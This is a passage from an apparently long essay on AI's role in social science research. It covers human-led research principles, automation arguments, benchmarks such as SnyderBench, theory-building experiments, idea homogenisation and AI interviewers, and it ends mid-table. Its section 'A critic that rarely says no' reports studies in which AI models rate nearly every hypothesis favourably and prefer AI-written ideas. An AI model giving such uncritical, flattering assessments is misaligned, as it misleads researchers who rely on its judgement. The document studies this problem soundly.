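- **Human direction.** Accountable people judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. Public institutions and the communities that research affects have authority over its goals and uses, and researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations.

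Under this test, how much a researcher can delegate depends on which part of the method produces understanding. A systematic review uses set rules to gather the studies on a question and assesses them together. If the literature is well structured, most of the understanding comes from the synthesis, so an AI system can find and screen the studies. In ethnography, a researcher spends time among the people she studies, and her relationship with them is the method, so sending an AI system in her place would produce a different study. Many qualitative researchers refuse to use generative AI for related reasons.

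The condition about structure matters a great deal in social science. Studies of whether neighbours help each other may appear under "social capital", "cohesion" or "informal support", and whoever screens them has to decide whether these are the same thing. That decision is already part of the synthesis, so a reviewer who delegates such screening gives up more than Heidari and Mohseni's example suggests.

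Nobody can observe whether a researcher chose a hypothesis herself or accepted the one an AI system ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore mostly check whether she can answer for the work without AI, in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. In their own paper, Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. Anthropic's Claude then identified four of the main objections and suggested the wording of the definition of understanding and the two-part test, which Heidari adopted with minor changes. By their standard this is acceptable, because two named people endorse the text and can defend it. But Claude helped determine which objections the paper answers, and readers would not have known that if Heidari and Mohseni had not disclosed it.

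### Five objections to the principle

The most serious objection is that if AI working alone could find a cure years sooner, people would die because of the insistence on human-led research. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework governs what scientists record as understood and doesn't stop anyone from using a treatment. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. A result from AI can likewise enter the record as "verified" once accepted methods confirm it, and become "understood" when people can explain, defend and contest it. In an emergency, researchers could skip the work of understanding during the research, but only if the stakes were exceptional and the decision was democratic and open. The results would then get priority for later explanation.

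This reply works for using results but not for discovering them, because money spent explaining one result can't be spent finding the next. Heidari and Mohseni concede this but say that understanding is worth the expense. Their case is stronger for social policy than for medicine. A drug that works in one country will usually work in another, but a job-training scheme may have worked only because local employers were short of staff, and a government that doesn't know this may copy the scheme in a place where employers have enough staff.

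Researchers already depend on experts whose work they can't follow, and some philosophers see relying on a reliable AI system as no different. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a researcher relies on a human expert, someone in the community understands the work, and others can question that person and hold them to account. This reply holds where nobody understands the AI system's result, as may happen with a long machine-made proof. Such cases will be rarer in social science, where a trained reader can usually follow a regression by reading the script.

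In social science, the volume of work is the bigger danger. In *AI All The Way Down*, Argyle, Busby and Gubler (2026) expect that AI will soon produce research faster than people can evaluate it, if it doesn't already. Heidari and Mohseni's test is weak against this danger because it requires only that the community *can* understand a claim, so a study that nobody has read seems to pass if any competent reader could follow it.

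A further objection is that AI systems might count as members of the scientific community if they can generate, explain and criticise claims. Heidari and Mohseni answer that science serves human ends, and understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. On its own, this answer nearly settles the question by definition. But the argument about self-government supports it, because voters can't contest a policy using an understanding that only a machine has. Heidari and Mohseni add that AI systems don't currently answer to professional norms or risk their reputations. They accept that this could change, and that the community would then have to decide whether to share the direction of research with AI systems.

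Suppose instead that an AI system knew human values perfectly. It could then choose research questions better than today's scientists and funders, who seldom consult the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI proposals but compare choosing research questions to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting. Schulz and colleagues, in an exchange published in Binz and colleagues, take the opposite view. They see no reason to hold back a system that has proven itself at picking fruitful topics, as long as it stays within ethical and legal limits.

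The election analogy works for a national research budget. It fits a single sociologist less well, since she probably chose to study home working without consulting anyone, and Heidari and Mohseni allow people to delegate many routine choices. But Schulz and colleagues' proposal needs human judgement too, because someone has to decide what counts as fruitful. A system that picks topics that lead to many citations may miss those that matter to people in poor neighbourhoods. The reply therefore shows that people must set the standards for choosing questions, but not that they must make every choice.

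The last objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Few researchers could compute by hand what their statistical software computes. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the past this understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists and toolmakers. When Stata drops respondents with missing answers, for instance, statisticians can still explain the rule and criticise it. AI, however, can take over a task without anyone acquiring the understanding that goes with it, and can also take over the checking that would reveal its errors. This is their most convincing reply, because it explains what is new about AI without claiming that older methods were better. It also implies a limit to the principle, since other researchers can delegate a great deal if their field keeps enough specialists who can do the work and question it.

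### The case for automation

The case for automation doesn't require AI to be flawless. In an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Andy Hall advice on AI and economic research* (2026), Hall admits that Claude made mistakes when it extended one of his old papers and has made many more since, but says human researchers are far from perfect too. On this view, AI's work should be compared with research as people actually do it.

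The old paper was the study of postal voting whose AI replication Straus later checked. The original took months, but in Hall's *The 100x Research Institution* (2026), Claude replicated and extended it in under an hour for about $10. Hall estimates that the extension would take a very skilled graduate student two full days, or $1,040 at $65 an hour. Claude correctly recorded when 29 of 30 California counties had adopted the policy, and the data it collected correlated above 0.999 with the figures Straus gathered by hand. However, it missed some races and skipped calculations for which it had the data.

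Hall's calculation leaves out the time needed for checking. Straus needed several days to verify what Claude had produced in an hour, so a researcher who audited every study that thoroughly would save little or no time. To save time, researchers have to audit a procedure once and then trust it many times. Hall's colleague Yiqing Xu and Leo Yang have built a system on roughly this principle. Researchers set the diagnostic checks in advance, and agents collect the data and code of published studies and apply the same checks to dozens of them. Earlier projects of that size took the team three to four years.

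The best argument for automation is scale, because the alternative to an automated study is often no study. Governments have enacted millions of policies, and researchers have rigorously evaluated only a tiny fraction. Project APE, which the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott runs at the University of Zurich, is an attempt to evaluate them without human researchers. Its agents choose a policy, find public data, estimate the effect and write a paper, which then competes in a tournament with papers forthcoming in leading journals. Hall proposes studies that update themselves after every election, and a database of the electoral rules of more than 100 democracies. Anyone who insists on human-led research has to explain why having no estimate for most policies is better than having an automated one that someone could check later.

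Messing and Tucker, in Brookings' *The train has left the station* (2026), also argue that AI agents could make social science fairer. Social scientists are seldom good software engineers, and many can't afford to hire one. With an agent, Messing turned a minimal version of a statistical method into a fully documented software package in just over a day. Researchers at poorer universities could do the same, and could run robustness checks they would once have skipped. But investors currently subsidise these agents, and Messing and Tucker warn that richer universities could pull ahead if prices rise.

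Some people also hope that AI will correct human bias. An article in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, lists mistakes, dubious methods, ideological bias and fraud among the failings of human social science. The hope is understandable, given the 73 teams' different verdicts on immigration and the dispute over whether politics explained them. But the article's examples of how AI performs are mixed. The economist Michael Wiebe gave AI tools the materials of a published study in which he had found several errors. They caught a key coding error but missed many other problems. In another test, 150 Claude Code agents analysed the same stock-market data and disagreed on some questions, partly because "trading volume" can mean either the number of shares traded or their dollar value.

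Even an AI system that was less biased than the average researcher could make a field's biases harder to detect. When 73 teams work independently, some of their errors go in different directions, and readers can tell from the disagreement that some results may be wrong. If most of a field relied on one model, the errors would tend to be similar, so readers would see less disagreement.

Automation works best when something outside the AI system shows whether a result is right. Hall describes AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes the code that trains a model, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the change only if a score improves. Social scientists have a comparable score for forecasting elections, but not for explaining why democracies persist. Hall doesn't expect AI to fully answer such explanatory questions.

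Where no such score exists, another AI system can judge the work, but then its judgements need checking too, a problem Argyle and colleagues call an infinite regress. They imagine a researcher who asks a language model to find emotional appeals in politicians' speeches without defining "emotional". If her results contradict earlier research, she can't tell whether she has discovered something or the model used the word differently. Argyle and colleagues have used AI judges themselves, and think researchers can stop the regress by testing the output against a concrete standard set beforehand.

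More studies may not mean more knowledge either. Palmer notes that the number of political scientists publishing papers tripled between 2003 and 2023 while the number of papers grew more than fivefold, and argues that universities reward papers when they should reward knowledge. Karpf (2026), in *Can AI replace social science researchers*, thinks the peer-reviewed article is probably finished as the main unit of academic work. Hall also wants more knowledge, not just more papers.

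Hall doesn't argue for replacing researchers altogether. He asked whether he could automate himself and concluded "not yet, and maybe not ever in the ways that matter most". He receives consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investment firm. An OpenAI grant paid for the series in which one of his essays appeared, although the publisher kept editorial control. These interests are a reason to check his figures, and he did ask Straus to check the main ones. The argument from scale doesn't depend on his figures, so these interests don't weaken it.

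### Who controls the tools

In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) objects to how companies and some scientists present automation. Crockett worries that researchers give up their "epistemic agency", meaning their power to decide what to investigate and how. Crockett, a psychologist whose lab uses machine learning to study social media, does not oppose AI as such.

Crockett describes two illusions. People under the illusion of objectivity treat a language model as a neutral source of truth, when it reflects the views of its engineers and of the people whose writing it was trained on. Those under the illusion of exploratory breadth mistake the questions that automated tools can address for all the questions about society. If many researchers make that mistake, the field becomes a monoculture in which a few methods and topics crowd out the rest. Hall shares this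 worry and thinks AI could pull social science towards whatever researchers can count.

Crockett also objects to corporate ownership of the models. Companies such as OpenAI don't disclose their training data, and they change their models to suit corporate goals, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce last year's result. As public funding shrinks, technology companies pay for more research, which gives scientists a reason to ask questions those companies like. Crockett recommends building tools for specific tasks, using open models with clear documentation, continuing to fund qualitative work, and disclosing industry funding.

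Crockett also says that marketing leads scientists to think AI is more capable than it is, but this has become less true as the systems have improved. The argument about ownership would hold however much they improved, because even a perfectly accurate model would leave a discipline dependent on the company that could alter it, raise its price or withdraw it. Heidari and Mohseni share this concern and call for open or publicly governed models.

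The recommendation to build task-specific tools is harder to defend. Schulz and colleagues answered a similar proposal from Bender, Bergstrom and West by pointing out that a general model saves researchers from building and learning a separate tool for every job. The rapid spread of coding agents suggests that many researchers agree. An open general model would keep that convenience and reduce dependence on one company, but it would not stop researchers from asking only the questions it handles well.

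### The dispute over the word "collaborator"

People who agree that humans should make the decisions still disagree about whether to call AI a collaborator. Schulz and colleagues compare working with a language model to working with a research assistant, because people tend to assume that ordinary software is right but expect an assistant to make mistakes, so they check the assistant's work several times.

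The other three groups in Binz and colleagues rejected the comparison. Marelli and colleagues pointed out that one can teach a human assistant, ask about their reasons and come to know their values. Bender, Bergstrom and West argued that people take responsibility for their mistakes and learn from them, while tools merely produce errors, for which the user is responsible. Botvinick and Gershman thought that a genuine collaborator would have to be something like a person. It might say that it would rather study another problem, or that it had solved one but didn't feel like explaining the solution. They concluded that AI should remain a tool however intelligent it becomes.

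Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, makes the objection more general. An agent in the philosophical sense acts with forethought and intention and reflects on what it does, and Margaryan argues that current machines do none of this. Calling one a collaborator therefore treats a person and a product as the same kind of thing. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, adds an objection about fairness that would hold however capable the system became. Calling the system a collaborator gives it credit for the labour of the people behind it, including people in the Global South, and hides an often exploitative arrangement.

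Richter and Schwabe (2025) argue instead that AI can count as a team member even though it lacks human-like shared understanding. Whether they are right depends largely on the definition of a team. AI would qualify if members need only contribute to a common task, but not if they must answer to each other.

The strongest practical objection to the word "collaborator" is that it obscures responsibility. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that human-like language in public policy encourages the belief that AI systems act independently of the people who design and deploy them. A researcher who writes that "Claude chose the model" creates the same impression. But calling the system a tool doesn't solve the problem. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) concludes that disclosure can reveal AI's involvement but can't determine who understands, endorses and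 answers for the resulting judgements. A note that researchers used AI "as a tool" doesn't determine this either.

Calling AI a tool may also make people less careful. Argyle and colleagues observe, from impression rather than measurement, that academics tend to trust AI tools more blindly than they trust their students. This supports Schulz and colleagues' practical point that a researcher can use the habits she has with a new assistant, such as asking for reasons and rechecking the work, without giving the system any credit or responsibility. Palmer goes further and would name a model as co-author if a human would have earned co-authorship for the same work. This conflicts with the usual view that an author must be able to answer for the paper.

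### Principal investigator, co-author or assistant

Both words describe a relationship between one researcher and one machine and leave out everyone else on the project. Davidson, a sociologist, considers what AI could do to a whole project team, whose members have different roles and tasks. His example is a principal investigator, who leads the study, working with a graduate student co-author and two undergraduate research assistants.

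| Type of project | Who works on it | What happens to the students |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | The four people | They search the literature, annotate data, run analyses and draft text |
| Augmented | The principal investigator, using AI for one task after another | AI does their tasks |
| Automated | The principal investigator, an agent and the sub-agents it directs | AI does their tasks and coordinates the work |
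| Hybrid | The four people and several agents | They keep their places, but their tasks change |

The principal investigator remains in all four. Davidson doubts that AI can replace the investigator entirely unless it becomes better than any researcher, and thinks that an astute researcher working with AI would still do most tasks better than an automated system. But the role shrinks in an automated project. An investigator who coordinates a team hears about odd variables and interviews that went badly, and makes many small decisions in response. When an agent coordinates sub-agents, it makes those decisions, and the investigator may see only the result.

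Research assistants are the most exposed to replacement. Messing and Tucker list literature searches, some data labelling, code review, graphs and statistical analyses among the tasks that agents already do, or may soon do, more cheaply than assistants. Graduate co-authors are less exposed to the extent that they contribute ideas as well as analyses. The same agent can be a tool for the principal investigator and a replacement for an assistant. Senior researchers who report that AI leaves the important decisions to people may be right about their own work but overlook the people who used to do the other tasks.

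Hall's experience shows that using agents doesn't have to mean hiring fewer assistants. Early in 2026, he imagined an institute in which a handful of senior scholars each directed dozens of agents, without the many graduate students of a traditional lab. Within months, he had hired more than ten research fellows, each with their own Claude subscription, because he found that people still had to supply ideas and judgement. But these fellows supervise agents, and Davidson's scheme can't show whether people learn to judge such work without doing it themselves.

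Davidson expects hybrid teams to work best. If agents take over part of the literature search, assistants have more time to annotate and validate data. A coding agent can let an undergraduate help with analysis that was previously beyond her, and a graduate student can take on decisions that the principal investigator used to make. Such a team also fits Heidari and Mohseni's principle better than an augmented team does, because more people understand the study and some of them will be running their own studies in ten years.

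Davidson hasn't tested this prediction, and hybrid teams may be hard to sustain. A principal investigator who compares Hall's figures of $10 and $1,040 has little financial reason to keep the student. Heidari and Mohseni would change the incentives by having funders accept mentoring as a grant cost and universities reward it in promotions. Hybrid teams also require trust. Davidson warns that an assistant may have an AI system annotate the data she was supposed to read, and the principal investigator would then be running an augmented project without knowing it.

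## Choosing the question and the design

With or without AI, a study begins with somebody's interest in a subject, which then has to be turned into something testable. A sociologist who wonders what working from home does to neighbourhoods, for example, needs a question, a theory and a design. An AI system can now offer her all three within minutes.

A question is testable if it specifies what a researcher will compare and some possible result would count as a "no". An example is "Do people who start working from home join more local groups within a year?" A theory explains why the answer might be yes. Perhaps people spend their old commuting time on clubs near home. If so, those who had the longest commutes should change most, and the data could contradict that prediction even if home workers do join more groups. People often choose to work from home, and those who do may already be more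 settled in the area, so her identification strategy has to account for this. She might look for a natural experiment, an event outside her control that divides similar people into groups almost by chance, such as a company closing some offices at short notice and keeping others open.

An AI system can list dozens of candidate questions and the earlier studies on each. It can suggest mechanisms, work out what each one predicts, and search for closures, cut-off dates and rule changes that might serve as natural experiments. Current systems do some of these tasks much better than others.

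### Better designs, weaker questions

The most direct test in social science is SnyderBench, from *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026). It compares AI proposals with the published work of James Snyder, a leading political economist who once supervised Hall. Hall and Myers asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose a causal study of American politics that joined an important question to a credible design. They gave the models summaries of 22 Snyder papers as examples of good work. Each model tried 15 times, which produced more than 260 usable proposals in total.

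AI graders and doctoral students in American politics then compared pairs of proposals, one from a model and one condensed from a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Hall and Myers picked students who didn't know Snyder's work well. For each pair, the students and AI graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important in American politics if nobody knew the answer yet.

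GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from whatever led those states to adopt it. Almost all the models the two companies released from January 2026 onwards beat Snyder on design, and these models looked for natural experiments. Most models still lost to Snyder on the value of the question. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, says that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93 per cent of its comparisons on design, but that no OpenAI model won more than half on the question. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did clearly better than Snyder on the question.

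The result on design is impressive but slightly overstates the models' ability. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and the models had learned from what methodologists have written since. The graders also compared written descriptions, so a model's proposal could rely on records that nobody kept, whereas Snyder had carried out his designs with data he could get.

### Does AI lack taste, or is there no standard?

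The human graders showed no consistent agreement on which questions were better. Hall and Myers think this could mean either that models lack experienced scholars' tacit sense of what makes political research important, or that "a good question" is not a stable enough idea for anyone to aim at. They suggest that a good question could be a "relational good", something people value because a human made it.

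That last suggestion fits the experiment badly, since graders who didn't know which question came from a person couldn't reward it for that. Random verdicts don't fit well either, because models would then have won about half their comparisons, and most won fewer. So the graders as a group were responding to something, unless a preference shared by the AI graders explains the gap.

One way to decide between the two readings is to give experts better conditions for judging and see whether they start to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. Discussion and filtering together raised agreement with other researchers'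 held-out judgements from 53 to 68 per cent (guessing would give 50). On the final 92 pairs, the paper puts human agreement at 77 per cent, while the best model, Fable 5, reached 60. So experts in that field share a standard, at least for clear cases, and the models fall short of it. If political scientists followed the same procedure and still disagreed, the second reading would look much stronger.

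Having each grader judge the same pairs again a month later would also help. Graders who agree with their own earlier judgements but not with each other are applying consistent but different standards. A model could then learn the standards of one school of thought, though Heidari and Mohseni would still have people choose which one.

Waiting to see which studies succeed is a poorer test of taste. *TastyBench* measures taste by how fast a paper collects citations. The models it tested predicted citation speed badly, but the paper suggests that citation speed may be a flawed measure.

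### Theories that impress

Theories can be judged against an outside standard because they make predictions. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, September 2026) compared 13 professors and 60 doctoral students with 25 language models at building theories about which academic papers discuss inequality. Contributors were given 13 features of a paper, such as its discipline and the estimated share of women among its authors. They chose the five that they thought best predict whether its title and abstract discuss racial inequality, and said in which direction. They also chose three pairs of features whose combination they thought matters. They did the same for gender inequality, wrote a theory to explain their choices and drew a causal diagram. They then saw the results of a machine-learning analysis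 of tens of thousands of papers and could revise their theory.

The score measures how well each person's list matches the machine-learning list. For single features, a correct choice adds 0.2 if its direction is also correct and subtracts 0.2 if its direction is wrong, so a perfect list scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. For pairs, each choice counts for a third. The researchers also averaged the predictions of everyone in a group and scored the result.

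| Prediction | Average person | Average AI model | All people combined | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individual models did significantly better than individual people on single features for gender and on pairs for race. Combining people's predictions helped more than combining the models', because people's mistakes were more varied and partly cancelled out. This gave the human group a significant lead on single features for race, the only significant difference between the combined scores.

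The AI theories were rated more highly than their predictions justified. Two senior academics, who rated a sample without knowing which theories were AI-written, preferred them to the human theories, and so did an AI judge that rated them all. The AI diagrams had about seven causal links and five unmeasured variables, while the human ones had about five and two. The AI judge gave higher marks to theories with more links, but those theories predicted no better, and Li and colleagues call the extra complexity partly "ornamental". A researcher who receives an AI theory should therefore check which links change the prediction and cut the others.

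People revised their theories more when their predictions had been further off. The models revised more than people overall, but by about the same amount whether their predictions had been right or wrong, so the fact that a model rewrote a theory is little evidence that the theory had failed. People and models also tended to overlook the same predictor. The share of female authors was among the strongest predictors of writing about racial inequality, yet only 18 of the 98 contributors picked it, so an AI system asked what a field has overlooked may just repeat what the field already believes.

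This is only one experiment, on correlations in published text, the kind of material language models are trained on, and the fixed format may have constrained the human theorists. It still shows that a polished AI theory needs to be tested against data before it deserves more confidence than a plain human one.

### A critic that rarely says no

A researcher with a question and a theory wants someone to challenge both. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, give reasons to doubt that AI will do this unprompted. They took 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post before journal review), about 9 per cent of them in social science, and extracted the puzzle behind each. They had 26 models propose hypotheses for these puzzles and sent each paper's authors five hypotheses to rate. The 5,259 scientists with usable answers gave 25,139 sets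 of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue the hypothesis.

Every model proposed null hypotheses less often than human authors, who did so in only 0.8 per cent of papers. A null hypothesis here means a prediction that an expected effect is absent, such as "working from home makes no difference to local group membership". In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, no model matched them. Some of the gap may exist because authors had preliminary results that the models lacked, but it remained when Bao and colleagues gave the models more of the paper or let them search the web.

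Second, the models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of a nine-point scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. The correlation between AI and human ratings never exceeded 0.35. Telling the models to use extreme scores barely widened the range. The models also favoured AI ideas. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30, compared with 6.20 for the authors' own.

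Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model, a system that learns from people's preferences to score outputs. They turned each scientist's ratings into pairs and taught a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-14B, to predict which hypothesis the scientist had rated higher. In social science, it was right 64 per cent of the time on novelty, 62 per cent on feasibility and 67 per cent on probability. The best general-purpose reward models they tried performed close to chance. Independent reviewers ranking pairs of conference submissions agreed 61 per cent of the time, though the comparison is loose because reviewers judge whole papers. A model can evidently learn a pattern in scientists' preferences, which counts somewhat against the idea that there is no standard at all, but the pattern is weak and reflects current taste.

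Scientists' taste in hypotheses has its own biases. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, even though they rated these as less novel. They also gave probability more than twice the weight of novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, regardless of how they rated them. All respondents knew that the ideas came from AI, so some of that reluctance may be a reaction to the source.

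The AI judges dated from 2025, and newer systems may be stricter. There is also good evidence that AI can criticise a finished paper. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a machine learning project in which agents checked each other's work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas. A finished paper or a program gives a critic something specific to examine, whereas judging a one-paragraph idea mostly means deciding whether it is worth pursuing, which Bao and colleagues found AI does poorly.

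A researcher should treat an AI tool's score of 7 out of 9, or its remark that her idea is promising, as almost uninformative. She will learn more by asking it for specific problems that she can check herself: the most likely reason she would find no effect, an earlier study that already answers the question, or a result that would count against her theory.

### When everyone asks the same systems

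AI proposals can help an individual researcher while narrowing the range of ideas in her field, as advocates of collaboration fear. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tests whether this happens with methods of analysis. For research questions, there is stronger evidence about what AI systems propose than about what researchers across a field publish.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, used five agent frameworks and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields, including economics and sociology. For each run, they supplied five related papers and asked for something novel. A program converted every idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distances between them. AI ideas in the same research area were closer together than human papers, with average distances of 0.554 and 0.599 respectively.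 The pattern held in every field except mathematics. Ideas from different models were only slightly further apart, at 0.570, so consulting a second model adds only a little variety. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the large one, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

Tang and Yang also found that AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than did later human papers that cited at least one of those starting papers. That comparison is less fair because an author may cite a paper for a passing point in a study of something else, and some of the human papers' extra distance comes from such citations.

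Bao and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses as varied as those of human authors, although older chat models converged on similar ones. The two results may be compatible, because Bao and colleagues gave each model a specific puzzle from a person's paper, while the agents had to find their own problem. Training can also increase variety. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), a small model trained to explore covered the equivalent of 1.4 more types of research, out of seven, than it did without the training. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI ideas were less diverse than human ones in all five datasets it compared, but the AI ideas came from GPT-3 and GPT-4 and were for things like businesses.

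Studies of published papers have reached different conclusions. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) compared more than 26,000 papers in eight fields, including psychology, with samples of work from the previous five years. The share of text that closely resembled a recent paper was small but roughly tripled, from 0.43 per cent in 2015–2020 to 1.34 per cent in 2025, and only about one in twenty matched pairs involved a citation. The rise seems to have begun in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the whole cause.

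*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found little change in topic diversity across 2.5 million papers, none of them from social science. Biomedical papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but most of this disappeared once the team removed standard phrases about licensing and authors' contributions. Doron-Arad and Mossel had filtered out much of this kind of text, so it probably doesn't explain their result. The two studies also used different measures. Bekkerman and colleagues averaged the difference between randomly chosen papers. Such papers hardly overlap anyway, so the average can stay flat while near-duplicates multiply.

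Even where topics narrow, the models' proposals may not be the main reason. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research by Hao and colleagues in which AI use raised individual scientists' output and citations three- to fivefold while the range of topics shrank. Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists may cause such narrowing themselves by picking the familiar and probable ideas from a varied list. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) distinguishes AI used as a research method, which may open up new questions, from AI used for searching, framing and writing, which may make common framings easier to repeat.

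### Using AI proposals without using their ranking

SnyderBench points to the danger that a system excellent at designs but mediocre at questions will tend to offer questions that have neat designs, and that a ranked list will put those questions at the top. The following sequence, for the sociologist interested in home working, separates choosing the question from choosing the design. Nobody has tested the sequence as a whole, but most of its steps address a finding above.

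1. Before she opens any AI system, she writes down four questions of her own. For each, she notes who would care about the answer and what they might do differently.

2. She asks three AI systems for ten questions each, without designs, scores or any order of merit. She gives each system different starting material, such as interview notes, a council report and a study from another discipline. She also asks which expected effects might turn out to be absent.

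3. She shuffles the 34 questions and removes any sign of where they came from. She will recognise her own, but the two colleagues who help her judge won't, so they can't mark a question down for coming from AI.

4. All three choose their top five separately and write a sentence in defence of each choice. Then they discuss the disagreements and revise. She makes the final decision and writes a paragraph on why the question matters. If all she can write is that the question seemed promising, she goes back to the list.

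5. Only now does she ask for designs. One system finds the office closures. It also mentions a tax office that recalled staff in alphabetical order of surname, which would make a cleaner experiment, but the only data from that office concern stress at work. She keeps the idea for another project. If the closures turn out to be unusable, she moves to the second question on her own list, not to the one with the best design.

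6. She checks the facts herself: whether the closures happened, whether staff knew early enough to move house, and whether anyone recorded group membership before and after. For the theory, she asks for the simplest version, a rival and a case for no effect, and keeps only the parts that lead to different predictions.

7. She asks a system to find faults in the plan, and gives it a second plan that she knows to be bad, without saying so. If it is equally polite about both, she ignores its praise and follows up only the faults she can verify.

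8. She dates the question, the theory and the design and files them before she looks at any outcome data, along with a note of which ideas came from AI. If a reviewer later asks why she studied group membership and not stress, the answer is already on file.

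## Collecting and interpreting what people say

Social scientists often study talk and text, such as interviews, open survey answers and speeches. The researcher may be part of the method here, because an interviewer's questions affect what people tell her and a reader's history affects what she notices. Having an AI system do the interviewing or reading can therefore change the study, even if the system does it well.

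### The interviewer as a measuring instrument

A standard survey asks everyone the same questions in the same words, so differences between the answers reflect differences between people. A semi-structured interview gives up some of that comparability for depth. The researcher writes a guide with the main questions, and the interviewer decides how to follow up on the answers. An AI interviewer can conduct thousands of these interviews at once, and the researcher can't sit in on them.

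A researcher can choose how much of an interview to leave to the AI. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, left it little to decide. For interviews with students about times they had needed help with their studies, the team wrote the main questions and suggested follow-ups in advance and set a maximum number of follow-ups. The AI interviewer could skip a question that the student had already answered, reword one to fit earlier answers, and write its own follow-ups. It was given the same instructions as human interviewers: ask one thing at a time, don't lead, don't judge, and accept a refusal. Other teams have supplied only broad themes and let the AI write the main questions too. Guven and colleagues decided against this because they wanted to be able to justify every main question themselves.

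Follow-up questions alone can affect a result. Suppose two home workers say they don't go out much. The AI interviewer asks one what she does in the evenings and the other whether he finds it lonely. If only he talks about loneliness, the difference may come from the question. Because the interviewer is part of the measuring instrument, Wu and colleagues want researchers to record the questions each person received, compare them with the version the ethics board approved, and measure whether the changes affected the evidence.

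Changing the language model also changes the research instrument. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had tested their instructions on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but GPT-5 came out shortly before they planned to start interviewing. Under the same instructions, GPT-5 let conversations drift and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so the team went back to GPT-4o. If a company updates its model halfway through a study, early and late respondents will in effect have different interviewers. Guven and colleagues avoided this by running a small open model on computers they controlled, which also kept confidential answers away from an outside company.

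Researchers can test an AI interviewer on simulated participants before using it with real people. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran five AI interviewers on three topics with 450 people, and then with simulated participants that differed in traits such as memory, talkativeness and willingness to disclose. They scored the interviews on 12 measures, including how many questions were leading or unclear and how much of the interview guide the answers covered. Scores with simulated participants predicted scores with real people well, with an average correlation of 0.86. But the simulation left out hostile participants and people with mental or physical impairments, and an untested interviewer could do the most harm to some of these people.

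An interview can also change the opinions it is supposed to record. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, asked 2,243 American adults about tariffs and about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally. They randomly varied whether people answered a fixed-choice question, talked to an AI interviewer, or did both, and in which order. People who talked to the AI first were 0.35 points more favourable to the immigration proposal on a seven-point scale, but there was no such effect on tariffs.

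Some people answered a fixed-choice question, explained their answer to the AI, and later answered the same question again. They were more likely to change their answer than people who had explained nothing, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs, and their answers moved very slightly towards the extremes. Simply asking "Why do you hold this position?" produced smaller changes in the same direction, so part of the effect probably comes from giving reasons at all. Researchers who need a figure comparable with earlier surveys should ask the fixed-choice question before the interview and use that first answer.

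### AI and human interviewers compared

Guven and colleagues also directly compared the two kinds of interviewer. They randomly assigned students to type their answers to the AI or to one of two people with some training in interviewing, and analysed 41 interviews. The students knew whether their interviewer was the AI or a person.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Average questions answered | 31 | 14 |
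| Average text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average text per answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Time to write the next question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| How specific the answers were (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

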